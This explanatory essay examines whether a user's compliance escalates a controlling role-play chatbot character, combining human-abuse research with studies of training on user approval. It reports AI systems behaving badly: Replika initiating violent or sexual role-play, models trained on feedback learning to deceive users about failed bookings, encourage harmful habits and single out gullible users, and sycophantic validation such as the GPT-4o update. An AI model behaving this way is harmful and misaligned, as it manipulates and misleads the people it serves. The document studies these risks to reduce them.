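Day's hidden instructions changed during the study. Under one set, it explored a topic in depth and kept to it even if the participant tried to deflect. Under the other, it readily followed the participant's cues and sometimes said it was bored and wanted to talk about something else. Participants described the first version as "pushy" and the second as having "a mind of its own".

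Users resisted in several ways. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own. Another got tired of being interviewed and began asking the questions himself, and Day went along with it. A third ended a session after ten messages because it annoyed her. In the researchers' diagram of a typical exchange, Day responds to a minimal answer by either offering a new topic or pressing for more.

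Whether a refusal works can therefore depend partly on instructions the user never sees. If Stefan is described as persistent, he may keep pressing after Ruth says "no." If he is meant to follow her lead, a brief answer might be enough to make him drop the subject.

The evidence from Day is limited, though. The researchers set out to study how participants perceived control, not to measure how often each version gave way. The instructions changed on fixed dates, so participants were not randomly assigned a version. Day was a friendly chatbot that asked people about their lives, and dropping a question about someone's weekend is a much smaller concession than dropping a demand that they stay at home.

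Twelve of the 22 participants also changed their behavior in response to Day's. One stopped sending it silly messages because he felt he was being mean to someone. Another felt bad when Day spoke as though it had feelings. If a chatbot that only asks questions can make people feel guilty about teasing it, users may find it much harder to refuse a character who threatens to break down emotionally.

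### Who starts the abuse

A refusal also means different things depending on who began the scene. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, distinguishes *chatbot-driven* abuse from *chatbot-simulated* abuse. In the first, the chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting, for example by sending unwanted sexual messages or becoming coercive. In the second, the chatbot and the user write an abusive role-play together. The report's other two categories cover chatbots that help a user abuse someone else and chatbots that make abuse seem acceptable.

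In a clear case of chatbot-driven abuse, a Replika user chose the "brother" setting but received sexual advances. At the other extreme, a user may choose a violent scene from a menu. According to the report, the role-play site Chub AI offers "domestic abuse" as a standard category. A character who becomes more controlling in that scene is doing what the user asked for.

Ruth's scene is harder to classify. Stefan makes his first demand without prompting, but she chose to talk to a character described as jealous. By turn 7 she is asking his permission to go out, so she is helping to write the scene. A conversation can start out driven by the chatbot and become one that both parties shape. To study the loop, researchers would have to label each turn separately, because a single label for the whole conversation would hide this change.

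Zhang and colleagues classify Replika's behavior in a similar way, by who started the harm and how directly the chatbot took part. In one of their role-play examples, the user's character falls to the ground, and Replika's character shoots them in the head. Replika then describes still worse acts, and the user reacts with shock. The user had given Replika an opening but had not asked for violence or agreed to it, so Zhang and colleagues call the chatbot the perpetrator.

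In another example, Replika's character arrives with two beers and a bottle of cocaine. The user replies that their own character has overdosed and died, and Replika's character takes off the dead character's sunglasses and drives away. The chatbot introduced the drugs, but the user made the scene far more extreme. Someone who looked only at who sent the first harmful message would attribute all of this to Replika. Zhang and colleagues give examples of these roles but do not count them, so their study cannot show how often the chatbot or the user was responsible for the escalation.

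There is little evidence of this kind. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six focused on Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

None of these studies held a scene fixed and varied only whether the user complied, said something neutral or refused. Yun and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but let participants answer as they liked. The other studies examined past conversations. Comparing Claude users who obeyed in 2025 with Replika users who refused in 2022 would not isolate the effect of compliance, because any difference could come from the model, the product or the people.

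The way each collection came about creates a further problem. Suppose 10,000 users tell a companion to stop, and it obeys 9,900 of them and ignores 100. People who feel ignored are much more likely to write about it, so suppose 20 of the 100 post on a forum, compared with 10 of the 9,900. In two-thirds of the forum's 30 accounts, the companion ignored the user, although it ignored only 1% of all the users who told it to stop.

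A study that collects only complaints leaves out even the ten successes. Every refusal in its sample would be a failed one, whether the companion ignored 1% of users or 50%. There would be more complaints at 50%, but their number also depends on how many people use the app and how many of them write reviews. The 800 Replika complaints come from such a sample, since the researchers kept only negative reviews before looking for harassment.

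Screenshots and interviews are selective in milder ways, because users choose what to share. Chen and Hiniker also recruited some people because they had already written publicly about their AI relationships. *The Dynamics of Delusion* recruited partly through a support group, which skews its sample further toward harmful cases.

Lawsuits are even more selective. Zhang and colleagues mention an October 2024 case in which a Florida mother sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. A legal complaint presents one side's allegations, and its lawyers have good reason to quote the most damaging messages. It can reveal conversations that researchers would not otherwise see, but it cannot show what the same character wrote to other users.

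Selective records can still disprove general claims, such as that saying no always works, but they cannot show whether refusal makes a chatbot milder on average.

Company logs aren't limited to users who complain, but they have a different bias. Users who dislike a character's first demand may leave, so the longest conversations will tend to involve people who complied. Suppose a character becomes one step more controlling every ten turns, whatever the user writes. If obedient users stay for 50 turns and users who object leave after ten, the logs would show five times as much escalation among the obedient users, even though their obedience had no effect on the character.

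Researchers with access to such logs could reduce this bias by comparing conversations at the same point, such as the reply that follows the character's second demand. They would then need to match users who had received similar demands and behaved similarly until then. Even so, a user who says yes at turn 3 may have wanted a possessive character all along and hinted at it in turn 1, so the model could be responding to the hint.

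## How the loop compares with escalation in human abuse

Psychologists who study family conflict face the same difficulty as anyone reading a chat log, because each side's behavior is both a response to the other's and a cause of what the other does next. Gerald Patterson, an American psychologist who worked with aggressive children and their parents, proposed the best-known account of how two people can make each other's behavior worse. Other researchers later applied it to couples.

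### How giving in trains both people

Patterson's *coercion theory* starts from everyday scenes. *Adult Maltese Women's Understanding*, a study of how childhood domestic violence affects family relationships, describes a typical one in which a parent scolds a child, the child behaves worse, and the parent backs off to stop the misbehavior. Next time, the parent is more likely to give up and the child is more likely to misbehave when scolded. Both have learned through *negative reinforcement*, in which a behavior becomes more frequent because it ended something unpleasant, in this case the misbehavior for the parent and the scolding for the child.

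Conflict can also grow when nobody gives in. *Parental Self-Efficacy and Child Externalizing and Internalizing Problems during Wartime* distinguishes parental submission, where the parent keeps meeting demands to avoid a fight, from power struggles, where both sides try to take control. Submission resembles user compliance, and a power struggle resembles hostile reciprocity.

| Step in the theory | In Ruth's scene | Counterpart in a chatbot |
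|---|---|---|
| One person applies unpleasant pressure | Hardly any at first, since Stefan asks kindly in turn 2 | The model can write pressure of any strength |
| The other gives in | Ruth agrees in turns 3, 5 and 7 | The user is a person and can give in as people do |
| Giving in brings relief | Ruth avoids disappointing Stefan or arguing with him | Real for the user, if she felt pressure |
| The demand succeeds | Stefan gets his promise and thanks her | The success is in the context as text, with no evidence that the model wanted it |
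| Both learn to repeat it | Ruth may agree sooner, and Stefan demands more | The user can learn lastingly, but the model's weights stay the same during the chat |

Ruth's side of the process carries over to a chatbot fairly easily, but Stefan's does not. The theory also better fits a scene in which Ruth first says no, Stefan sulks or threatens, and she then gives in, because he would learn that harshness works. Here Ruth agrees at once to a friendly request, so a human Stefan would learn that asking nicely works. According to Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026), in *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, coercive conflicts can begin with both partners becoming more hostile, each trying to make the other back down. Some resistance is therefore part of how the pressure rises.

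Mitnick and colleagues connect the theory to the *matching law*, a rule from research on learning. It predicts that people divide their behavior between two options in proportion to how often each one pays off:

share of hostile attempts = hostile successes / (hostile successes + friendly successes)

If a jealous man gets his way six times a month by shouting and twice by asking nicely, the rule predicts that he will come to shout in about 75% of his attempts. The rule covers only how often he shouts, so it does not by itself predict louder shouting or larger demands.

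A language model could break this rule because a failed demand remains in its context as an example to copy. If Stefan repeats demands that Ruth has refused as often as those she has accepted, he is copying his own earlier lines regardless of whether they succeeded.

### A test with teenage couples

Mitnick and colleagues tested coercion theory on 209 couples aged 14 to 18 in and around New York. The couples spent about an hour on tasks that included discussing their own disagreements and building a Lego model against an unrealistic deadline. Trained observers coded each partner's behavior from video in five-second intervals. Both partners also reported any psychological or physical aggression in the past year.

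The researchers counted how often one partner stopped being hostile just after the other became hostile. People whose partners backed down this way were slightly more likely to have been aggressive in the relationship. Answering hostility with hostility was not significantly linked to aggression, although an earlier study of somewhat older couples had found a link. The newer result favors Patterson's idea that yielding matters more than returning hostility.

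Yielding accounted for only about 1.7% of the differences in psychological aggression and 2.5% of those in physical aggression, and neither share was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study also measured everything at about the same time, so it is unclear whether the yielding or the aggression came first. People may back down quickly because they have learned that their partner is dangerous.

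The measure would also miss Ruth's three agreements. A person counted as backing down only if they were hostile first and then stopped, and Ruth is polite throughout. The result is about softening during an argument, which is not quite the same as obeying.

Research on parents and children covers longer periods, with mixed results. The *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes theories in which coercive cycles persist, escalate as children grow and later spread to teachers and other children. *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* cites long-term studies in which children's aggression predicted how they later saw their parents' behavior, and evidence that parents and children influence each other. But in one study of adolescent girls, problem behavior predicted less parental support later, while the girls' perceptions of parenting did not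 predict their problem behavior.

### Rules, surveillance and isolation

Coercion theory describes how two people argue, but one of them may also be taking away the other's freedom, which is called *coercive control*. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) define it as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a person's freedom to act. The sociologist Evan Stark developed the idea in a 2007 book, which they say shifted attention from counting assaults to the liberty a controlling partner takes away.

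All three appear in Ruth's scene, with surveillance in turn 2, rules in turns 4 and 6, and isolation in turn 8. Stefan also gives a kind reason at the start. Chang and colleagues cite a theory that control is harder to recognize when it looks like care.

Researchers tested whether AI assistants recognize controlling behavior by a partner. A scripted user said that her boyfriend wanted to see her location, and asked for help writing a letter apologizing for having refused and promising to share it. The researchers sent eight versions of this request, in each of nine languages, to seven models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Some replies were contradictory. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the user that her boyfriend's argument was manipulation, then drafted a letter in which she agreed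 to share her location.

A model that can identify controlling behavior in a stranger's relationship may still write such behavior when it plays Stefan. It needs to know what control looks like to play him convincingly. The test therefore shows little about how these models would behave in role-play.

In *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023) combined data from 45 studies and found that exposure to coercive control correlated with post-traumatic stress (0.32) and depression (0.27). They had expected stronger links than for psychological abuse in general, but the correlations for psychological abuse were about the same, at 0.34 and 0.33. These correlations were measured at a single point in time and come from relationships between people.

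A human partner can also enforce the rules. Lohmann and colleagues list threats against children and pets, restricted access to money and medical care, stalking, and interference with contraception. Stefan can do none of this. His ban on the dinner works only if Ruth obeys it, though she may do so out of guilt or attachment, as some people with possessive AI companions did.

### Attachment under intermittent mistreatment

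Some people remain attached to a partner who hurts them, even after leaving. Donald Dutton and Susan Painter called this *traumatic bonding*. They argued that strong attachment can form when one person has much more power than the other and alternates between mistreatment and kindness.

*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (Dutton and Painter, 1993) tested the idea by interviewing 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships and following up six months later. Their attachment had fallen by only about 27% by then. The strongest predictors of continued attachment were how intermittent the abuse had been and how the balance of power had shifted. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at the follow-up.

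That is a strong association, but the women described their relationships after they had ended. Those who still missed their partners may have remembered more of the good periods, which would make the abuse look more intermittent than it was. The *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* concludes that no theory of these attachments is widely accepted.

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025), in *The Invisible Abuser*, question whether the theory gives enough weight to what abusers do. They interviewed 18 British women who had stayed with abusive partners because of their feelings for them. All were financially independent, and none reported that threats or other outside pressures kept them in the relationship. Most had been left by their partners and wanted them back. The women described men who alternated between charm and cruelty and used stories of shared childhood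 trauma to create closeness. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe argue that abusers deliberately create the bond as a means of control.

The interviews give good reason to look at the abuser's behavior, but they cannot establish his intentions because the researchers heard only from the women. The researchers also chose women who had felt attached, so the sample cannot show how often such treatment leads to attachment.

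A chatbot can alternate between warmth and coldness without any strategy, because its word choice is partly random. The same message from Ruth might get a tender reply on one attempt and an accusation on the next. The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* quotes Lesiak comparing the abusive relationships to a slot machine, with unpredictable wins and sudden losses. A button that regenerates a reply has some of the same unpredictability, but the user can keep pressing it until Stefan is nice. Traumatic bonding would explain why Ruth comes back to Stefan, but it wouldn't explain why he asks for more.

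### Why people agree to growing demands

In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published a classic experiment on gradual compliance. Claiming to represent a consumer group they had invented, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to let five or six men spend two hours in the house listing every household product. Of the 36 women who heard only this request, 22% agreed. The researchers had called another 36 women three days earlier to ask eight questions about the soap they used, and 53% of this group agreed to the visit.

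Another group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. Only 33% then accepted the visit, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The difference between agreeing to do something and doing it may matter for role-play, where a user can promise to text Stefan without ever sending the text.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first been asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door* effect.

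Later research usually found a smaller effect. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 37 results from experiments with requests for help or donations and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which would raise a 30% rate of agreement to about 49%. Their checks gave mixed results on whether unpublished failures had inflated this average. The earlier meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that even under the best conditions the correlation was 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, and that the technique works only when the request serves a good cause.

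Stefan's first request might qualify, since he presents it as a way to keep Ruth safe, but a ban on seeing friends would not. Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. After doing something wrong, people were, if anything, more likely to do something good.

The technique can backfire in a situation much like Ruth's. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. People were more likely to agree if someone else asked or two days had passed. When the same person asked again immediately, as Stefan always does, they were less likely to agree than people who had heard only the large request. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes such mixed results to several processes working at once. For example, agreeing can make people see themselves as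 helpful or committed, but a second demand can make them feel pushed and resist.

Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment added an authority figure. Forty men believed they were giving electric shocks to another participant, who was really an actor, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The supposed shocks started at 15 volts, and the experimenter told the men to increase them by 15 volts each time, up to 450. If they hesitated, he told them to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) reached the maximum.

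In Milgram's obedience experiments, the small steps between shock levels made it hard to find a place to stop, because a participant who had just pressed the 150-volt switch needed a reason why 165 was different. But small steps alone were not enough to make most people escalate to the maximum. In a later version, Milgram let participants choose the level themselves, and only 1 in 40 used the highest switch.

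Researchers still dispute what the experiment measured. In 1968, Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. That objection fits role-play well, since a user who knows that Stefan is fictional may obey him simply because nothing is at stake. *Avoidance*, a project description from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), takes up another account, that participants had to choose between two unpleasant options, hurting someone and defying the experimenter. Ruth may face a milder version of this conflict if she wants to see her friends but hates to upset Stefan.

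Ethical rules now prevent a full repeat of the experiment, so Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues ran a partial one in Poland, reported in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2017) that "a striking majority" of people were still willing to shock a helpless person. Three times as many people refused when the person receiving the shocks was a woman, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. One of the Polish researchers told Holistic News, in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that the wider project had tested about 700 people and looked for conditions that reduce obedience.

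In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), the same group had 20 people take instructions from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. According to Science in Poland, two people in each group withdrew, all of them late in the sequence. With only 20 people per group, two withdrawals are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 32%, so the study could have missed a real difference. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* found that 63% of participants obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human when the work was boring. People do take orders from machines, though perhaps less readily than from humans. Both robots stood in the room and acted with the researchers' authority, whereas a jealous boyfriend character in an app has only the authority the user gives him.

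These experiments may help explain why Ruth goes along, but not why Stefan asks for more. Freedman and Fraser chose the large request in advance. Milgram's shock levels rose in 15-volt steps whether the participant was calm or trembling. In both cases, participants' compliance determined how far they went through a fixed script, but it didn't change the demands. A character description that tells Stefan to grow more possessive would work the same way.

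### Whether partner violence usually gets worse

Scott Feld and Murray Straus found that many husbands who had assaulted their wives in one year did not do so in the next, including some who had been severely violent. Their study, *Escalation and Desistance of Wife Assault in Marriage* (1989), used a national survey that questioned married Americans twice, about a year apart. Some violence continued or became more severe, but the results did not support the assumption, which people often make, that an abusive relationship keeps getting worse until someone leaves.

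A relationship can still be unsafe after a year without an assault. Feld and Straus counted violent acts using Straus's Conflict Tactics Scale, which does not separate coercive control from other abuse, so Lohmann and colleagues excluded studies that relied on it alone. A husband may have fewer occasions for violence once his wife has stopped seeing her friends, and a count of assaults would show this as an improvement. Similarly, Stefan's demands might level off once Ruth has agreed to everything.

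The sociologist Michael Johnson argued that researchers were mixing two kinds of relationship. *Situational couple violence* grows out of particular arguments and often involves both partners. *Intimate terrorism* is a lasting pattern of violence, intimidation, isolation and control. Johnson expected the second kind to escalate more often. He also pointed out that shelters and courts mostly see intimate terrorism, while general-population surveys mostly pick up situational violence. Researchers who use different samples can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the usual course of abuse, and both can be right about the people they studied. Complaints about chatbots differ from company logs in the same way.

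According to the research that Mitnick and colleagues review, teenage relationships in which aggression appears very early most often end in a breakup. Aggression also tends to persist more in couples who stay together than among people who move on to new partners, which suggests that the relationship contributes to the aggression beyond the two partners' personalities. A comparable test for role-play would pair the same user with different characters, and the same character with different users.

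Many violent men do not get worse, so human abuse does not support a general rule that escalation continues once it starts. We therefore cannot infer from it that Stefan must get worse.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A controlling partner gets something from control, such as company, sex, housework or reassurance. Nobody has established that a language model has a need for power, or that it gains anything when Ruth stays home. It can write a jealous man's lines without being jealous. The model may therefore lack the motive that Lesiak and Gelsthorpe emphasize and the reward that coercion theory depends on. But a company may supply a substitute if it trains or selects models to keep people talking.

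Memory also works differently. An abusive partner and the person he abuses both remember last week's argument. Without saved memories, a new chat returns Stefan to his original description, while Ruth may arrive already used to giving in. If she agrees more quickly each time, each new scene could escalate faster even though the model and its instructions have not changed.

Unlike an abused partner, Ruth can also delete turn 4, rewrite Stefan as easygoing, or close the app without fear that he will follow her. A chatbot is therefore much easier to escape in principle, though less so for a user who has come to feel responsible for the character.

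On the other hand, a chatbot is always available. A couple may have one serious argument a week, with work, sleep and other people in between, while Ruth and Stefan can exchange forty messages in an hour at three in the morning. If intensity grows by 5% a round, as in the earlier growing loop, it doubles in roughly 14 rounds. That might take months between people, but it could happen in one evening in a chat, with no friend around to notice.

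### Influence is not blame

Saying that compliance feeds escalation can easily sound like blaming the person who complied. Patterson described each person in such a conflict as both "victim and architect of a coercive system". This is a bad description of someone who gives in because refusing would get them hurt, though it may be fair for two evenly matched people shouting at each other.

Research on abuse has long made this mistake. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe list theories that attributed women's attachment to violent men to masochism, helplessness or codependency, and largely left out what the men did. They compare this to treating every traffic accident as the pedestrian's fault and rarely investigating the driver. One woman they interviewed spent hours wondering whether she had done something to make her partner suddenly turn on her.

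Mitnick and colleagues suggest teaching teenagers how backing down can reward hostility, ideally along with ways for both partners to calm down together. This advice can also be dangerous for someone living with a violent partner, because refusing to back down could lead to injury. Giving in may be the safest choice, even if it makes the next demand more likely.

Users of role-play characters rarely face that danger, but the same distinction applies to them. Ruth's "all right" may change what Stefan writes next, but she did not choose how the developer trained the model, and she may never have seen his full description. The people who made those choices decided how he would respond to a yes, and they can change that response for every user at once.

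## How training can strengthen or weaken the loop

Developers shape how a character responds when a user agrees mainly through training, and users' reactions can become part of that training. Suppose Stefan turns his request into a rule in turn 4, and Ruth enjoys the scene enough to press the thumbs-up button. Her vote has no effect that evening, but if the company trains its next model to earn more such votes, that model's Stefan may make rules sooner, for Ruth and for everyone else. This second loop takes weeks or months and involves many users at once.

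### How approval becomes a reward

A *reward* is a number that scores a reply during training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated replies more likely. The signals can measure whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it. People cannot rate every reply, so developers often train a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

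A thumbs-up rewards the new rule in turn 4 only if Ruth likes it. If the company instead rewards replies that keep people chatting, a promise to obey and an hour of angry argument both count in Stefan's favor. A preference model reflects the tastes of whoever compared the replies, and Sharma and colleagues point out that most such comparisons capture only short-term preferences.

In the two-line model of the loop, training can raise or lower both the character's self-influence (a) and its reaction to the user (b).

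### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much training on user approval can change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They then trained it on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behavior in all four settings they tested.

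| Setting | What the simulated user did | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asked for a booking, unaware that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Wondered whether to take a risk, such as skipping medication | To leave out the dangers |
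| Politics | Asked a question that revealed their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The advice setting comes closest to rewarding the model for user compliance. Simulated users who took the risk had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the model's later replies. The model therefore gained when users took the harmful action, and learned to make that more likely. Williams and colleagues call this part of the setup unrealistic.

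They also tested whether the harm depends on having many users who reward it. In the therapy setting, they made only some users easy to win over and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to pick them out and treat everyone else properly. For example, a chef called Mateo confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him, "Your wife needs to be more submissive".

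A companion app that saves memories about its users could supply similar notes. A model might then learn to make demands mainly of people who enjoy obeying, or who seem to. This is an inference, since none of the four settings was role-play and the training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The harm grew across rounds of training, but the experiment did not test whether it grew over a long chat. Attempts to train on conversations of up to ten steps were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

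Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

The other safeguard had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all. It warned one person that subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. A filter meant to catch controlling characters could fail in the same way. It might remove "No, you can't go" and leave "Go and enjoy yourself, I'll be fine here alone", which could keep Ruth at home just as well.

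### When the model cannot tell users apart

The model in the therapy experiment could distinguish users by what they wanted. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied the case where a model can't. The researchers used RLVER, a method that trains empathetic chatbots with a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In RLVER's standard mix of simulated users, about a quarter privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from 0% to 50% and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each mix.

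The researchers then gave the model 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model cleared 34% of these at-fault posters of blame. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised that figure by three to four points, while training without such users left it unchanged. After training with these users, the model still distinguished the two groups of posters as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both.

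Asking for honesty gave almost no protection. Among at-fault posters, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to say if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the model mostly targeted those who wanted validation, as in the earlier experiment. It cleared people who asked for validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and usually became stricter with everyone else.

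If this pattern holds for role-play, users who enjoy possessive characters could make those characters more possessive for people who dislike it. A model that could see each user's tastes might instead become possessive only with users who seem to want it. Neither outcome would help Ruth much, because choosing a character described as jealous marks her as someone who likes jealousy, even if she later changes her mind.

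### What real users approved of

Simulated users approve of whatever their instructions tell them to. Sharma and colleagues studied real users by examining more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

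When conversations showed signs of actual harm, ratings fell below average only for some kinds of harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted judgments that were not their own, received far fewer thumbs-up than average, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still scored above average, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

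These ratings come only from users who chose to give them. They apply to whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply. They still suggest that a company that rewards its model for thumbs-up votes would, on average, reward some of the conversations it should worry about.

A preference model does not necessarily reproduce this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each. The preference model then selected the reply it rated highest from samples of increasing size. Its ratings have more influence when the sample is larger, so if it had favored disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would have risen with sample size.

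The share barely changed, so this preference model neither strengthened nor weakened the slow loop on these prompts. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes labeled nearly identical replies differently.

### The GPT-4o update

A version of the slow loop reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

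The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said users' saved memories could worsen the effect in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

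User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether people like it, so such a test isn't an independent check.

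The case shows that approval can change a deployed model's behavior within a single update. Several changes arrived together, so it does not isolate the effect of the votes. OpenAI's account also concerns an assistant, not role-play characters.

### Teaching a character to stay at one level

The most direct remedy would be to train on long scenes in which the character stays recognizable but his demands stop growing. In one scene, Ruth promises to text Stefan, and he thanks her, admits he gets jealous, and asks what she is wearing to dinner. In another, she refuses and he stays calm, so that the model doesn't learn to keep him calm only when she agrees. If this worked, it would lower both b and a, since neither Ruth's agreement nor Stefan's earlier demand would lead to a larger one. The scenes would have to be long because safety training has tended to make unwanted behavior rarer at first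 without slowing its return as examples of it accumulate in the context.

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on role-play characters. They first measured the risk by adding dialogue from 21 villains to a small model's training data. As the villains' share rose from 0% to 50%, the model improved in character knowledge and style but did worse on tests of bias and offensiveness.

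Their remedy was to have the model write two scores before each reply, one for playing the character well and one for safety, and then write a reply to match. Training gave safety more weight when the user's message was close to the villain's typical subject matter, such as a question to the Joker about bombs. Safety improved with only a small loss in role-play quality. This changes b, but it probably wouldn't catch Stefan, because "I promise" is a harmless message and each of his demands is only slightly larger than the last. The safety tests also used multiple-choice questions, which can't measure escalation.

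Training that removes too much menace from a model's characters makes its fiction dull. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from four moral levels. Each performance started with 5 points and lost some whenever the model broke character.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
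| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, roughly where a possessive boyfriend belongs. Models struggled most with manipulative and deceitful traits, and often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. A clumsy attempt to make Stefan less manipulative could therefore make him shout more. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and models that strongly emphasize safety did especially badly as villains. But the researchers compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

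### Training for relationship guidance

Anthropic has tried a form of multi-turn training on a related problem, sycophancy in personal guidance. Its paper *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Typically, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romance into ordinary friendliness.

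People also pushed back on Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all the guidance conversations, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios from the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behavior.

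To test the results, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as their own. This directly tests how a model is influenced by what it appears to have already said, and Anthropic compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas of personal guidance.

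Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement, since much else changed between the two models. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to break with a bad pattern in its own context, which in role-play would mean a lower value of a. A researcher could run the same kind of test with Stefan by giving a new model the first seven turns and counting how often it lets Ruth go to dinner.

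The training may not transfer so well. It taught Claude to hold its position when a user objects, which is useful when Claude gives advice but a problem when it plays a character who has just told someone to stay at home. If a model learned this too broadly, its Stefan could be harder to stop. Anthropic measured sycophancy in guidance and not in fiction, so neither that risk nor the harm to storytelling is known.

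### Rewards for whole conversations

Rating each reply separately can reward every step of an escalation. Suppose Ruth would rate Stefan's four messages 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, with the 2 for the message sent after he has cancelled her evening. Training on those ratings makes messages like the first three more likely, even though they led to the fourth. If she instead gives the whole conversation a 3, the low score counts against all four messages. This would lower both a and b if escalating scenes reliably ended badly. But it also penalizes the harmless request in turn 2, and training needs many more conversations to isolate the message that caused the problem.

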